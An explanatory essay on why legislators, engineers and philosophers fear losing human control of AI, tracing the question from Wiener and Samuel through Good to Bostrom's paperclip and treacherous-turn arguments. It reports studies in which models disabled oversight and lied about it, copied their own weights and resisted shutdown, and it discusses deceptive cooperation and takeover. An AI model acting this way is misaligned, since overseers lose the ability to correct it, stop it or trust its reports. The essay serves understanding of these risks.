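# Why legislators, engineers and philosophers fear losing human control of artificial intelligence

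## What human control of AI means and how it could be lost

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or stop what it does. Legislators, engineers and philosophers have all feared that people could lose this ability, but they have focused on different questions. Legislators ask who has the power to stop a system that is doing harm, and whether the law requires anyone to use that power. Engineers ask how to build the system so that it stops when told to. Philosophers have mostly asked what would happen if an agent more capable than people had goals that differed from theirs.

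Few of the people who fear losing control of AI oppose the technology, and most expect it to do great good. In *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) list earlier warning of epidemics, treatment tailored to each patient and faster drug discovery among the likely benefits, and they think AI might help people reason better about morality. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point to current uses in healthcare, research and education, and argue that societies will get the full benefit only if they manage the risks. These benefits also make control harder to keep, because a hospital or ministry that depends on a useful AI system loses them whenever it switches the system off.

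### The basic terms

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by taking actions, with little or no human involvement. For example, a chatbot asked about a lost parcel will explain how to claim a refund, while an agent will fill in the claim, attach the receipt and write again a week later if the refund hasn't arrived.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose systems currently available, so the systems it covers change with each generation. It includes the newest model behind a well-known chatbot but not the spam filter in an email program. *Superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. Chess programs already beat every grandmaster, but only at chess. A single superintelligence would have a similar lead over doctors, lawyers, engineers and negotiators in their own fields.

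*Alignment* is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want it to pursue. An email assistant is slightly misaligned if it deletes every unread message because its owner asked for an empty inbox. In that case, the owner stated the goal badly, but an AI can also learn the wrong goal when the goal is stated well. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old place, because it had learned to go there rather than to collect the coin.

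*Human oversight* means that a person watches an AI system at work and can intervene. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal oversees a learner in this way, but the pedal helps only if the instructor can follow what is happening on the road. Whittlestone and Clarke doubt that oversight would work at all when a system's decisions are too fast for humans to follow or make no sense to them. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs without sufficient oversight set off a trillion-dollar fall in the stock market that lasted about 36 minutes.

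### Control and its loss in the International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 started a recurring survey of research on AI risk, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, defined control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour if it acts in unwanted ways. It defined loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

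The February 2026 edition changes the wording slightly. Bengio and colleagues now define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it. Their longer discussion of loss of control describes regaining it as "either extremely costly or impossible", although their glossary keeps the older phrase about a clear path. The new wording also covers cases where people know how to regain control but doing so would be too costly.

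Such a state could come about in two broad ways, which the 2025 edition describes more fully. In *active* loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. Someone may have designed or instructed a system to behave this way, but researchers have focused mostly on unintended cases, which would come from misalignment. In *passive* loss of control, people give up control without any system undermining it. They hand over important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they stop checking because they trust the results and no rule requires them to check.

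Bengio bases the worry about passive loss partly on research into automation bias, people's tendency to rely on a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. The other cause he names is competition, since a company or government may delegate more than it would like to in order to stay ahead of a rival. Neither cause requires a very advanced system, or even a faulty one. The 2026 edition, however, reduces passive loss to a footnote and covers some of the related material in a chapter on human autonomy, so its assessment of loss of control addresses the active kind.

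Bengio and colleagues make that assessment using three conditions. A system would need capabilities sufficient to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and an environment that gave it the opportunity. They added the environment to the previous year's two main factors. It covers how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, which resources and channels the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. It is also the condition legislators can most easily control, since people choose where to install a system.

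By early 2026 there was some evidence of the relevant capabilities, nearly all of it from laboratories. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then gave false accounts of it. In one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a new server. Such instructions push models hard, so these results are better evidence of what models can do than of what they would do unprompted. Bengio and colleagues read them as early signs. The models typically failed in basic ways or got caught, and Bengio and colleagues concluded in February that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. That was before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Experts disagree about the future. Some find loss of control implausible because they expect that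 AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others consider even human extinction plausible.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

All of this concerns control *of AI*. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that this starting point is too narrow, because humanity ultimately cares less about how AI behaves than about such things as a reliable supply of food. They also complain that people who write at length about losing control seldom say what control is. Their own definition of control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states.

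They add that the goal must not be something that would happen anyway. The sun rises reliably whatever anyone does, so nobody controls the sunrise. The buyer of a lottery ticket doesn't control the draw either, even if she wins, because she could not win reliably. They call whoever sets the goal an *entity*, which may be a person, a company, a government or a loose community, and they call the means by which it reaches the goal a *system*. The two can overlap, as when a teacher sets the goals for a class and also plays a large part in reaching them.

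Control in this sense comes in levels and always belongs to some person or group. A delivery company can control whether parcels go out on time without controlling how each driver steers the van. Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control. An invented case helps show how each could fail.

Suppose a town of 30,000 people puts an AI agent in charge of its water supply. The agent runs the pumps and valves, doses chlorine, orders supplies and sends out repair crews. The town council sets the goals, above all safe, affordable water at every tap. One engineer is always on duty and can override the agent or switch it off.

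**Setting and resetting goals.** The council must be able to choose its goals and change them when circumstances change. Goals form a hierarchy, from ideals (a healthy town) down through strategy (enough water in dry summers) and tactics (a reservoir more than half full until August) to operations (run the north pump tonight). A deadlocked council loses this ability completely, at least for a while. A less noticeable failure seems more likely. Suppose the agent has drafted the annual targets for ten years, the council has approved them, and no councillor now understands them. In a drought, the council wants homes and the hospital to have water before the golf course does, but nobody knows how to put that priority into the agent's settings. The agent keeps using last year's settings, and the town fails to meet a much higher goal because nobody could reset a small operational one.

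Reaching a goal takes a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening in which each round of sensing also picks up the effects of the last intervention. Any of these functions can fail. If the town fitted sensors only in its newer districts, the agent can't detect contamination in the old quarter. Chin and colleagues give the similar example of a bus company that plans its routes from the data of people who use its app and so overlooks the elderly. The decision can be wrong even when the reading is right, as when the agent attributes a sudden drop in pressure to a broken gauge because that was the cause of most earlier drops. The intervention can also fail, for example if the agent closes the correct valve forty minutes too late.

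The engineer in the control room forms a second loop, since she must also sense, decide and intervene. She learns about the network mostly from summaries that the agent writes, so she cannot reliably tell when to press the override button, even though it works.

**Control requires enough capacity.** Even a working loop is not sufficient if the disturbances are larger or more varied than the available responses. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby set out this principle in 1956 as the law of requisite variety. If a hard frost bursts thirty mains in one night and the town has two repair crews, the agent cannot keep the water running, however capable it is. Chin and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it will do in practice, and the town could also fail on the latter count if it owns a reserve well that somebody once excluded from the agent's permissions and then forgot. The agent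 can also be the disturbance. Four hundred alarms an hour from it would overwhelm one engineer, even if every alarm were correct.

**Sub-goals aligned with higher goals.** In this account, two goals are aligned if acting on one helps achieve the other, and misaligned if it jeopardizes the other. Suppose the council tells the agent to cut the electricity bill. The agent lowers the bill by pumping at night, when power is cheaper, but it lets the pressure drop in the afternoon and the top floor of the hospital loses water. The council could add a rule against low pressure, but Chin and colleagues warn that enforcing alignment often reduces capacity. The same rule could prevent the agent from draining a burst pipe. The council therefore needs to check each new rule against the emergencies in which it would interfere.

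### Control over the AI and control over the water

The town could keep control of its AI agent and still lose control of its water supply. The agent might follow every instruction and stop the moment the engineer presses the button. But if the last people who could run the pumps by hand retired years ago, and the manuals describe equipment that the town has since replaced, pressing the button would also turn off the taps. The town would still control the AI system by the 2025 definition, since it could oversee, adjust and halt it. This is passive loss of control on a small scale. When it happens slowly across a whole society, it is called gradual disempowerment.

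In the opposite case, the override fails and the agent keeps running the pumps in a way nobody wants. The town still has hand-operated valves, a separate well and a crew that practises with both every spring. It has an unpleasant week, but it keeps control over what it cares about despite having lost control over the AI. Chin and colleagues hold that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and that they might keep what matters to them without directly controlling the AI.

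The valves and the well protect the town against an agent that has merely gone wrong. An agent that worked against the town and could foresee the crew's actions would be a different kind of disturbance, since it could adapt to each countermeasure. By Ashby's law, the town would need a range of responses to match the agent's, and against a sufficiently capable opponent it presumably could not have one. If that is right, the second separation has a limit, and people can control what they care about without controlling the AI only while the AI is fairly weak or fairly harmless. A believer in active loss could accept the whole framework of Chin and colleagues and still give priority to the off switch.

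But the framework is so broad that a drunk driver and a heating system too weak for a blizzard both count as cases of lost control. Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have long been possible and don't require anything near superintelligence. They leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to context, which is reasonable for a general theory but awkward for anyone drafting a law, who needs to know when a threshold has been crossed. The International AI Safety Report's definition is too narrow. It covers disasters that would be impossible or extremely hard to reverse, which are what most people fear. But a town with an obedient AI agent would count as in control even if no one there could work the pumps, and the problem would appear only when the town needed to shut the agent off.

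How soon such cases could become common depends partly on how long AI systems can work unattended. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled human and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026), it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks, so the number mostly reflects the limit of the test, and stronger models have come out since. In February, Bengio and colleagues had given a length of about half an hour for programming tasks that agents complete reliably, which is a stricter standard. The clearest figure for code comes from Anthropic, which reported in "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the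 code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic did the counting itself, and the figure does not measure how closely its engineers reviewed the code.

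## Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel disagree about learning machines, 1960

In 1960, two Americans, Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel, argued in the journal *Science* about whether people could lose control of machines that learn. Wiener thought people could. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a program that learned to play draughts (checkers), thought the fear came close to a belief in magic.

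### Wiener's argument

Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this may make them "both effective and dangerous". He rejected the popular opinion that a machine can't be original because only what someone put into it can come out. He also rejected the conclusion many people drew from it, that a machine must always stay subject to its makers, who can step in or change its policy whenever they like.

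His evidence came from draughts. A simple game-playing program scores each legal move on a few factors, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, multiplies each score by a fixed weight and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also periodically reviews the record of past games, works out which weights would have best matched the games won, and uses them from then on.

Suppose one move gains a piece but loses two points of mobility, while another gains three points of mobility but no piece. If a piece has a weight of 10 and mobility a weight of 1, the first move scores 8 and the second scores 3. If the review of past games changes the weights to 4 and 2, the scores become 0 and 6, and the program chooses the second move instead. The programmer chose the factors and wrote the rule for revising the weights, but no one chose the new values.

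Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a draughts program could clearly beat its programmer. He credited IBM and didn't mention Samuel by name. In his view, these machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. But Samuel could still switch the computer off, and the program could only pick legal moves, so by the usual definition he kept control. He could no longer predict how it would play, though. Wiener also noted that the programs were clumsy in the endgame, because they used the same strategy on a nearly empty board as on a full one.

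Wiener thought learning machines became dangerous when they were also fast. He granted that people might, in principle, come to understand any machine they build, but they may need far longer to do so than the machine needs to finish its task, and by then their criticism is useless. Having a way to stop the machine is not enough, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work well but he can't stand up because he gets no sensation of where his limbs are. The waterworks engineer who relies on the AI agent's summaries has much the same problem.

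If people notice a mistake too late, a great deal depends on what they told the machine to do in the first place. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also expected armies to use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train such a machine on real wars of that kind, since enough of them would probably leave no one alive, so it would have to learn from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation. When people can't interfere efficiently with a machine once it has started, Wiener concluded, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which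 we really desire". (Stuart Russell's later answer was to build machines that start out unsure what people want.)

The bottle factory is a good example of a badly stated purpose, but a poor example of a machine acting too fast for people to stop it. The owner has six months, which is plenty of time to visit a warehouse, and he fails because he doesn't look. The flash crash of 2010 is closer to the problem of speed that Wiener had in mind.

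### The intelligent slave

Wiener thought the owner of a learning machine was in much the same position as a slaveholder. He wrote that slavery is cruel and also self-contradictory. The master wants a slave who is both subservient and intelligent enough to help him, but "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." Wiener gave the example of a clever Greek philosopher who was enslaved by a duller Roman and must often have directed his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes.

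Wiener gave little argument for this beyond the example, but the stories he retold elsewhere in the article suggest one. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son, who has been killed by factory machinery. A servant who follows instructions that literally does more harm than good. A good servant works out what his master would want in cases the instructions don't cover, and sometimes departs from the instructions. But the more the servant knows that his master doesn't, the harder it is for the master to check whether a departure serves the master's wishes or the servant's own. The master can forbid such departures and lose most of the benefit, or allow them and trust the servant.

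People want a learning machine because it can find methods they would have missed, but they fear it for the same reason, since they can't be sure beforehand what its methods will lead to. If Samuel's draughts program had only ever played the moves he would have chosen, he could have predicted it perfectly, and it would have played no better than he did. Wiener did expect machines to help, but he later warned in *God & Golem, Inc.* that the future would be "not a comfortable hammock" with robot slaves in attendance (quoted in The Marginalian, 2019).

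The conflict seems weaker than Wiener made it sound. A civil servant who is much cleverer than her minister may still serve him faithfully because she wants to. The Greek philosopher threatens his master's authority mainly because he has wishes of his own, and Wiener had not shown that a machine would have any. Nick Bostrom tried to fill this gap in 2014 by arguing that almost any final goal would give a capable agent reasons to resist being stopped.

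In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) kept both of the master's wishes in his definition of the control problem, which asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He argued that it can't do so completely. He also rejected the obvious remedy of a machine that follows orders precisely, because orders can be ambiguous or contradict one another.

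### Samuel's refutation

The press called Wiener a new, better-educated Samuel Butler when it covered his warnings, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*. Butler was a Victorian novelist who imagined machines coming to dominate people, and Wiener had cited him with some sympathy. Arthur Samuel's refutation appeared in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and gives out nothing that people have not put in, apart from the occasional malfunction, according to passages reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are either ones the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones the machine derived from those by following the programmer's rules. Samuel argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human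 will is an illusion.

Samuel's argument is a good answer to anyone who fears that machines will develop purposes of their own, so it weakens the comparison between a machine and a slave. It also keeps responsibility with people, which clearly mattered to Samuel. Two decades later, commenting on one of Wiener's older papers, Samuel (1981) still complained that those who shared Wiener's outlook were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

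But the bottle factory example doesn't require a machine with a will. The purpose is the owner's throughout, and he still goes bankrupt. The British statistician I. J. Good made a related point in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), observing that a homing missile behaves as if it were motivated, whether or not it can feel anything. The missile is just as dangerous to the people under it if its intentions are really the programmer's.

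Wiener had made nearly the same point as Samuel. In the older paper, which Samuel dated to 1952, Wiener wrote that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel quoted the line with approval and thought it should calm people down, though it describes the war game equally well.

In the reprinted passages, Samuel doesn't answer Wiener's point about speed. A program can follow its author's instructions exactly and finish before he realises they were wrong. Samuel came closer to answering the point about unforeseen means, because his "subsidiary intentions" allow for intermediate aims that no one wrote down. He counted these as the programmer's because they follow from the programmer's rules. But people often can't foresee what follows from their own rules. For example, the definition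 of pi determines every digit, but mathematicians still have to calculate them.

Other researchers of the time saw the difficulty in saying that a computer can do only what it is told. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, agreed that this was true "in a sense", but noted that people can program a machine to search for a solution they don't know how to find. I. J. Good thought the saying was becoming less convincing, and gave draughts as one reason. His other reason was a program that proved theorems. When asked to show that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, it showed that the triangle AOB was congruent to its mirror image, BOA. Good considered some of the programs' proofs better than those their programmers would have thought of.

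In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and by 1981 he could point to two decades in which computers had done a great deal of good and no machine had taken over anything. He described Wiener's later writing as an almost paranoid obsession and his fears as largely unjustified. Yet he also thought that Wiener would have been far more afraid if he had foreseen how fast and complex computers would become. Those two decades are evidence against Wiener's sense of urgency, but they are weaker evidence against his argument, which concerned machines that learn and act faster than people can follow, because few computers in 1981 did both.

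### When training replaces programming

The draughts program fell between a conventional program and a modern AI model. Samuel wrote its factors and its learning rule, and the program set the weights. Because each weight belonged to a named factor, he could see from the numbers, for instance, that the program had come to give mobility more weight. The developers of a modern AI model write a training procedure and choose the examples and rewards, and training then sets billions of unlabelled weights. When a conventional program goes wrong, an engineer can look for the faulty line and change it, but a trained model has no such line, so its developers usually have to train it further and test whether the fault has gone.

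Samuel's claim that nothing comes out which has not been put in is therefore still true in one sense, because people supplied the procedure, the data and the chance that determine what the model does. But they need not have intended the behaviour or been able to predict it. The video-game agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place fits Samuel's account badly. A subsidiary intention should serve the main one, but going to that place stopped doing so when the researchers moved the coin.

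Some of the pioneers regarded this unpredictability as the whole point of learning. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, wanted machines to learn from experience. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) quotes him as calling it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that it grew into a form its teacher had intended all along. I. J. Good proposed saying that a machine had made a judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision, and he expected training by reinforcement to produce such judgements. Wiener's worry about control also starts from the fact that designers may not fully understand a learning machine's decisions.

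### Turing in 1951 and Good in 1965

Turing (1951) had already suggested that thinking machines would soon surpass people. He did so in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk on a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. The machines would not die, he said, and they could improve their thinking by talking to each other. He said people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He did not explain why more capable machines would want control, so Samuel's objection applies to him more directly than to Wiener.

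Turing also said in 1951 that people might keep such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", although humanity would still feel greatly humbled (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). This would require people to recognise a strategic moment when it came, which Wiener doubted they could do nine years later.

Good was more hopeful than either Wiener or Samuel, and stated the stakes more starkly. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he predicted an "explosion" once machines could design better machines, and thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He believed the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. He later expected medicine to advance greatly every month, and guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

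Good gave the best-known version of his argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He still favored building one early, and *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by declaring that human survival depends on doing so.

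People who quote the passage often leave out the condition, as Gizmodo points out, and keep only the promise. But the condition is odd because it relies on the machine to solve the problem of controlling it. If the machine is docile enough to give honest advice, its makers have already solved much of the problem, and if it isn't, they would be foolish to follow its advice. Good's idea could still work if people could check the advice without trusting its source, as a mathematician can check a proof she could never have found. They would also have to finish checking before the machine's next step made the advice out of date, which is the same difficulty about time that Wiener raised.

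## Nick Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would be hard to control, 2014

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at the University of Oxford, argued that a machine could be dangerous without having wishes of its own. Wiener had given no reason to think that a machine would have such wishes, and Samuel was sure that it wouldn't. Bostrom argued that a capable enough machine could take control away from people in pursuit of almost any goal, including a dull one that its makers had chosen. He wasn't against building such a machine, and he later tried to calculate when people should build one.

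Bostrom first published the core of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which discussed what goals a very intelligent machine might have and what it would do to achieve them. His 2014 book added an account of how quickly machines might overtake people and how much power the first one to do so could gain.

### The paperclip factory

Bostrom never set the argument out in numbered steps, and he hedged much of it, as the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence*. A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is a step towards a final goal. The argument runs roughly as follows.

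1. People could build a superintelligence.
2. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (the *orthogonality thesis*).
3. Most final goals would give a superintelligence reasons to survive, to keep the goals it has and to gain resources (*instrumental convergence*).
4. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage, so that nobody could stop it from getting its way.

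Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence would probably take control away from people, and might kill them, unless its makers manage to give it a final goal that suits people.

Bostrom's best-known example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A stationery company might build one to run its factory and let it improve its own software. Each improvement might then make it better at finding the next, as I. J. Good expected in 1965, until it is far better than any person at engineering, finance and persuasion.

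Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can use that skill to pursue almost any goal, so a highly intelligent machine wouldn't necessarily reject a goal that seems silly to us. He pictured intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at almost every point. There are a few exceptions, since a very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. The factory's AI would still have the goal of making paperclips even if it understood perfectly well that its owners wanted a profitable business.

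A superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has reasons to do things nobody asked for. It has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then make no more paperclips. It also has a reason to stop its owners from changing its goal to making staples, because that would mean fewer paperclips. More steel, more electricity and better computers would help it make more. People could threaten its plans, and their bodies contain atoms that it could turn into something else.

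The owners might try to avoid this by asking for a small number of paperclips. Bostrom considered an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32. After making them, it could still use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. It would have no reason to stop if it had nothing better to do and checking had no downside, even though each check would be worth less than the last.

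As long as rival companies, the police and other AI systems can stop the factory's AI, its best plan is probably to obey the law and buy its steel. If it had a decisive advantage over them, it could take the steel instead.

These premises don't show how likely the makers are to choose the wrong goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people for defending the modest claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible and then writing as if they had shown it to be likely. Bostrom argued for this step separately. He thought it would be technically easier to build an AI that calculates the digits of pi than one that values human welfare, and that a goal stated in words could go wrong as badly as the wish in "The Monkey's Paw". For example, an AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into a permanent grin.

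### The treacherous turn

Bostrom thought that an obvious precaution, testing the AI while it is still weak and giving it more power only if it behaves well, could fail completely.

Suppose the company has built one of two AI agents and doesn't know which. One wants what the company wants, while the other wants only paperclips but is clever enough to realise that the company will switch it off if it steals steel. Neither steals any. If the company started out thinking the two equally likely, it should still think so after a thousand perfect tests, because either agent would have passed them all.

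Bostrom calls the moment when the second agent stops cooperating the *treacherous turn*. The agent's goal does not change. Cooperating gets it the most paperclips while it is weak, but once it is strong enough, it can get more another way. In the 2012 paper, he had already warned that such an agent's behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" when it expected to do better by destroying people than by working with them.

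The book describes how a good safety record could mislead everyone. Early driverless vehicles crash because they are stupid, and accidents become rarer as the vehicles improve. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI, and for a long time they are right. But a system clever enough to behave well for strategic reasons would produce the same decline in accidents. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that AI will cure diseases, because years of useful work in hospitals would persuade people to trust a system with more responsibility.

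The argument applies only to evidence from behaviour, so researchers who could read an AI's goals directly from its internal workings might tell the two agents apart. It also assumes that the agent hides its goal without a slip from the moment it first has a reason to. An agent of middling ability might try this too early and get caught, which would at least warn people. It is also uncomfortable that the theory counts bad behaviour as evidence of danger but gives good behaviour no weight at all. Still, banks and intelligence services have the same problem with patient fraudsters and spies, and they don't solve it by watching for good behaviour.

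### Could a superintelligence think better of its goal?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that the argument relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they accept that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and that people could not control it, and they also accept orthogonality. But they object that the two claims can't be combined to support a conclusion. In their view, the claim about superintelligence concerns *general* intelligence, the whole range of human thinking, while orthogonality is true only of *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

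Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a computer playing a board game. A chess program is no threat while it considers only the chessboard, but it becomes a threat if it can look beyond the board and realise that it would play better with control of the electricity supply. They argue that a program able to do this should also be able to ask whether winning at chess is worth it. They find it arbitrary that people who fear superintelligence imagine a Go program thinking "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but never imagine it thinking that it is better to keep a promise than to break one.

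The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could consider any thought that people can. But to decide whether another goal would be better, it needs a standard for what makes a goal better, and its only standard is its present goal. If the paperclip AI considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, and it will nearly always carry on making paperclips.

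Häggström describes one exception, in which a paperclip AI would change its goal because doing so would leave more paperclips in existence. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip AI agrees to care about ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees.

He also admits that his reply would fail if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: that there are objective moral facts, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and that knowing them would compel it to act on them. He doubts that all three are true, but concedes that his reply is slightly circular because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal. Bostrom had tried to avoid the issue in 2012 by arguing that even if a fully rational agent would have to be moral, a machine might lack whatever faculty that requires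 and still be extremely good at planning.

Häggström seems right that an agent can understand a moral reason without acting on it. A con artist has to understand his victims' feelings very well to rob them. Müller and Cannon's question is a stronger objection to the idea that a real AI would have one fixed final goal. People don't seem to have one, and nobody can settle by definition whether trained machines will.

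If Müller and Cannon are right, orthogonality no longer supports the conclusion, because a true superintelligence might reject a foolish goal. They still expect a highly capable instrumental AI to do very serious damage if people design or use it badly. A moral superintelligence might not be safe either. Bostrom considered that the true morality might require as much pleasure as possible, in which case the machine might replace people with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

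### Does a machine need a drive to dominate?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, argues against instrumental convergence. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, LeCun (2019) argued that people have a survival instinct, and the urge to dominate that comes with it, because they evolved. He argued that AI has neither because it did not evolve. According to Business Insider, he later told the Financial Times that intelligence "has nothing to do with a desire to dominate", even among humans, and gave Albert Einstein as an example.

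Bostrom agreed with this objection, which is close to what Samuel told Wiener and is a good one to make against the *Terminator* films. He opened his 2012 paper by warning against reading human passions into machines, and he avoided the word "drive", which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had used for similar tendencies in 2008. Bostrom pointed out that people have no drive to fill in their tax returns, but do it because failing to would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. He thought an AI might avoid being switched off for a similar reason.

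Einstein is also a less clear example than he seems. He had no apparent wish to rule anyone, but in 1939 he signed a letter to President Roosevelt about uranium because he feared a German atomic bomb. He wanted to influence a government in order to serve another goal.

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), a sceptical reporter asked Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, whether a chatbot has a survival instinct. Much like Bostrom, Hinton answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will see the need to survive. Current models have acted to avoid shutdown in tests, though the reporter objected that the researchers had practically given the models the motive and the method.

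If LeCun were right that machines would have neither an urge nor a reason to seek power, Bostrom's conclusion would not follow. The remaining dangers would be accidents and people who order an AI to dominate others.

### Do most goals really lead to power?

Gallow has a more careful objection to instrumental convergence. He uses decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice, to ask what we should expect a superintelligent agent called Sia to do if we knew nothing about her desires. He represents her desires by assigning a number to each possible outcome. To find an act's *expected utility*, Sia multiplies the number for each outcome by the probability that the act would lead to that outcome, then adds up the results. She chooses the act with the highest total. Gallow draws the numbers at random, so that no outcome is favored in advance, and works out which acts she would tend to choose.

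If Sia has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. This is true even if one of them is to take over the world's steel industry, since for every set of desires that favours doing so, an opposite set favours not doing so. Gallow thinks Bostrom moved too quickly from claiming that something would be useful to an agent to claiming that the agent would try to get it. Being a billionaire would help most people with their plans, but few try to become one, because trying takes years and usually fails. And if Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, trying to take over the world first would delay her.

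When an agent with random desires has three or more options, it is slightly more likely to choose acts with more predictable results. It is also more likely to choose acts that leave more choices for later. Suppose Sia can take prize A now, or wait and pick from B, C, D and E. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she will take A only one time in five.

A similar calculation suggests that she will often protect her desires. Suppose that with new desires she would certainly choose A, while with her present ones she could choose either A or B. Keeping her present desires then gives her the better of two outcomes instead of just one. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same random distribution, keeping her desires will give the better result two times out of three.

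None of this amounts to a general bias towards survival or resources. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which lets her choose again if she survives. Because roulette leads to more choices, desires picked at random are more likely to favour it. The bias towards keeping her desires is more worrying, since it might lead her to resist people who want to shut her down and change those desires. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. On their account, an agent is instrumentally irrational if it neglects the means to a goal it has, and an agent that drops a goal no longer has it.

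The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that Gallow's result assumes total ignorance of the AI's goals. Developers know something about what they are building, and this could make matters better or worse. An AI trained to increase a company's profits has more use for money and computers than one with random desires. They also grant that an AI might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, much as most states compete with their neighbours without exterminating them.

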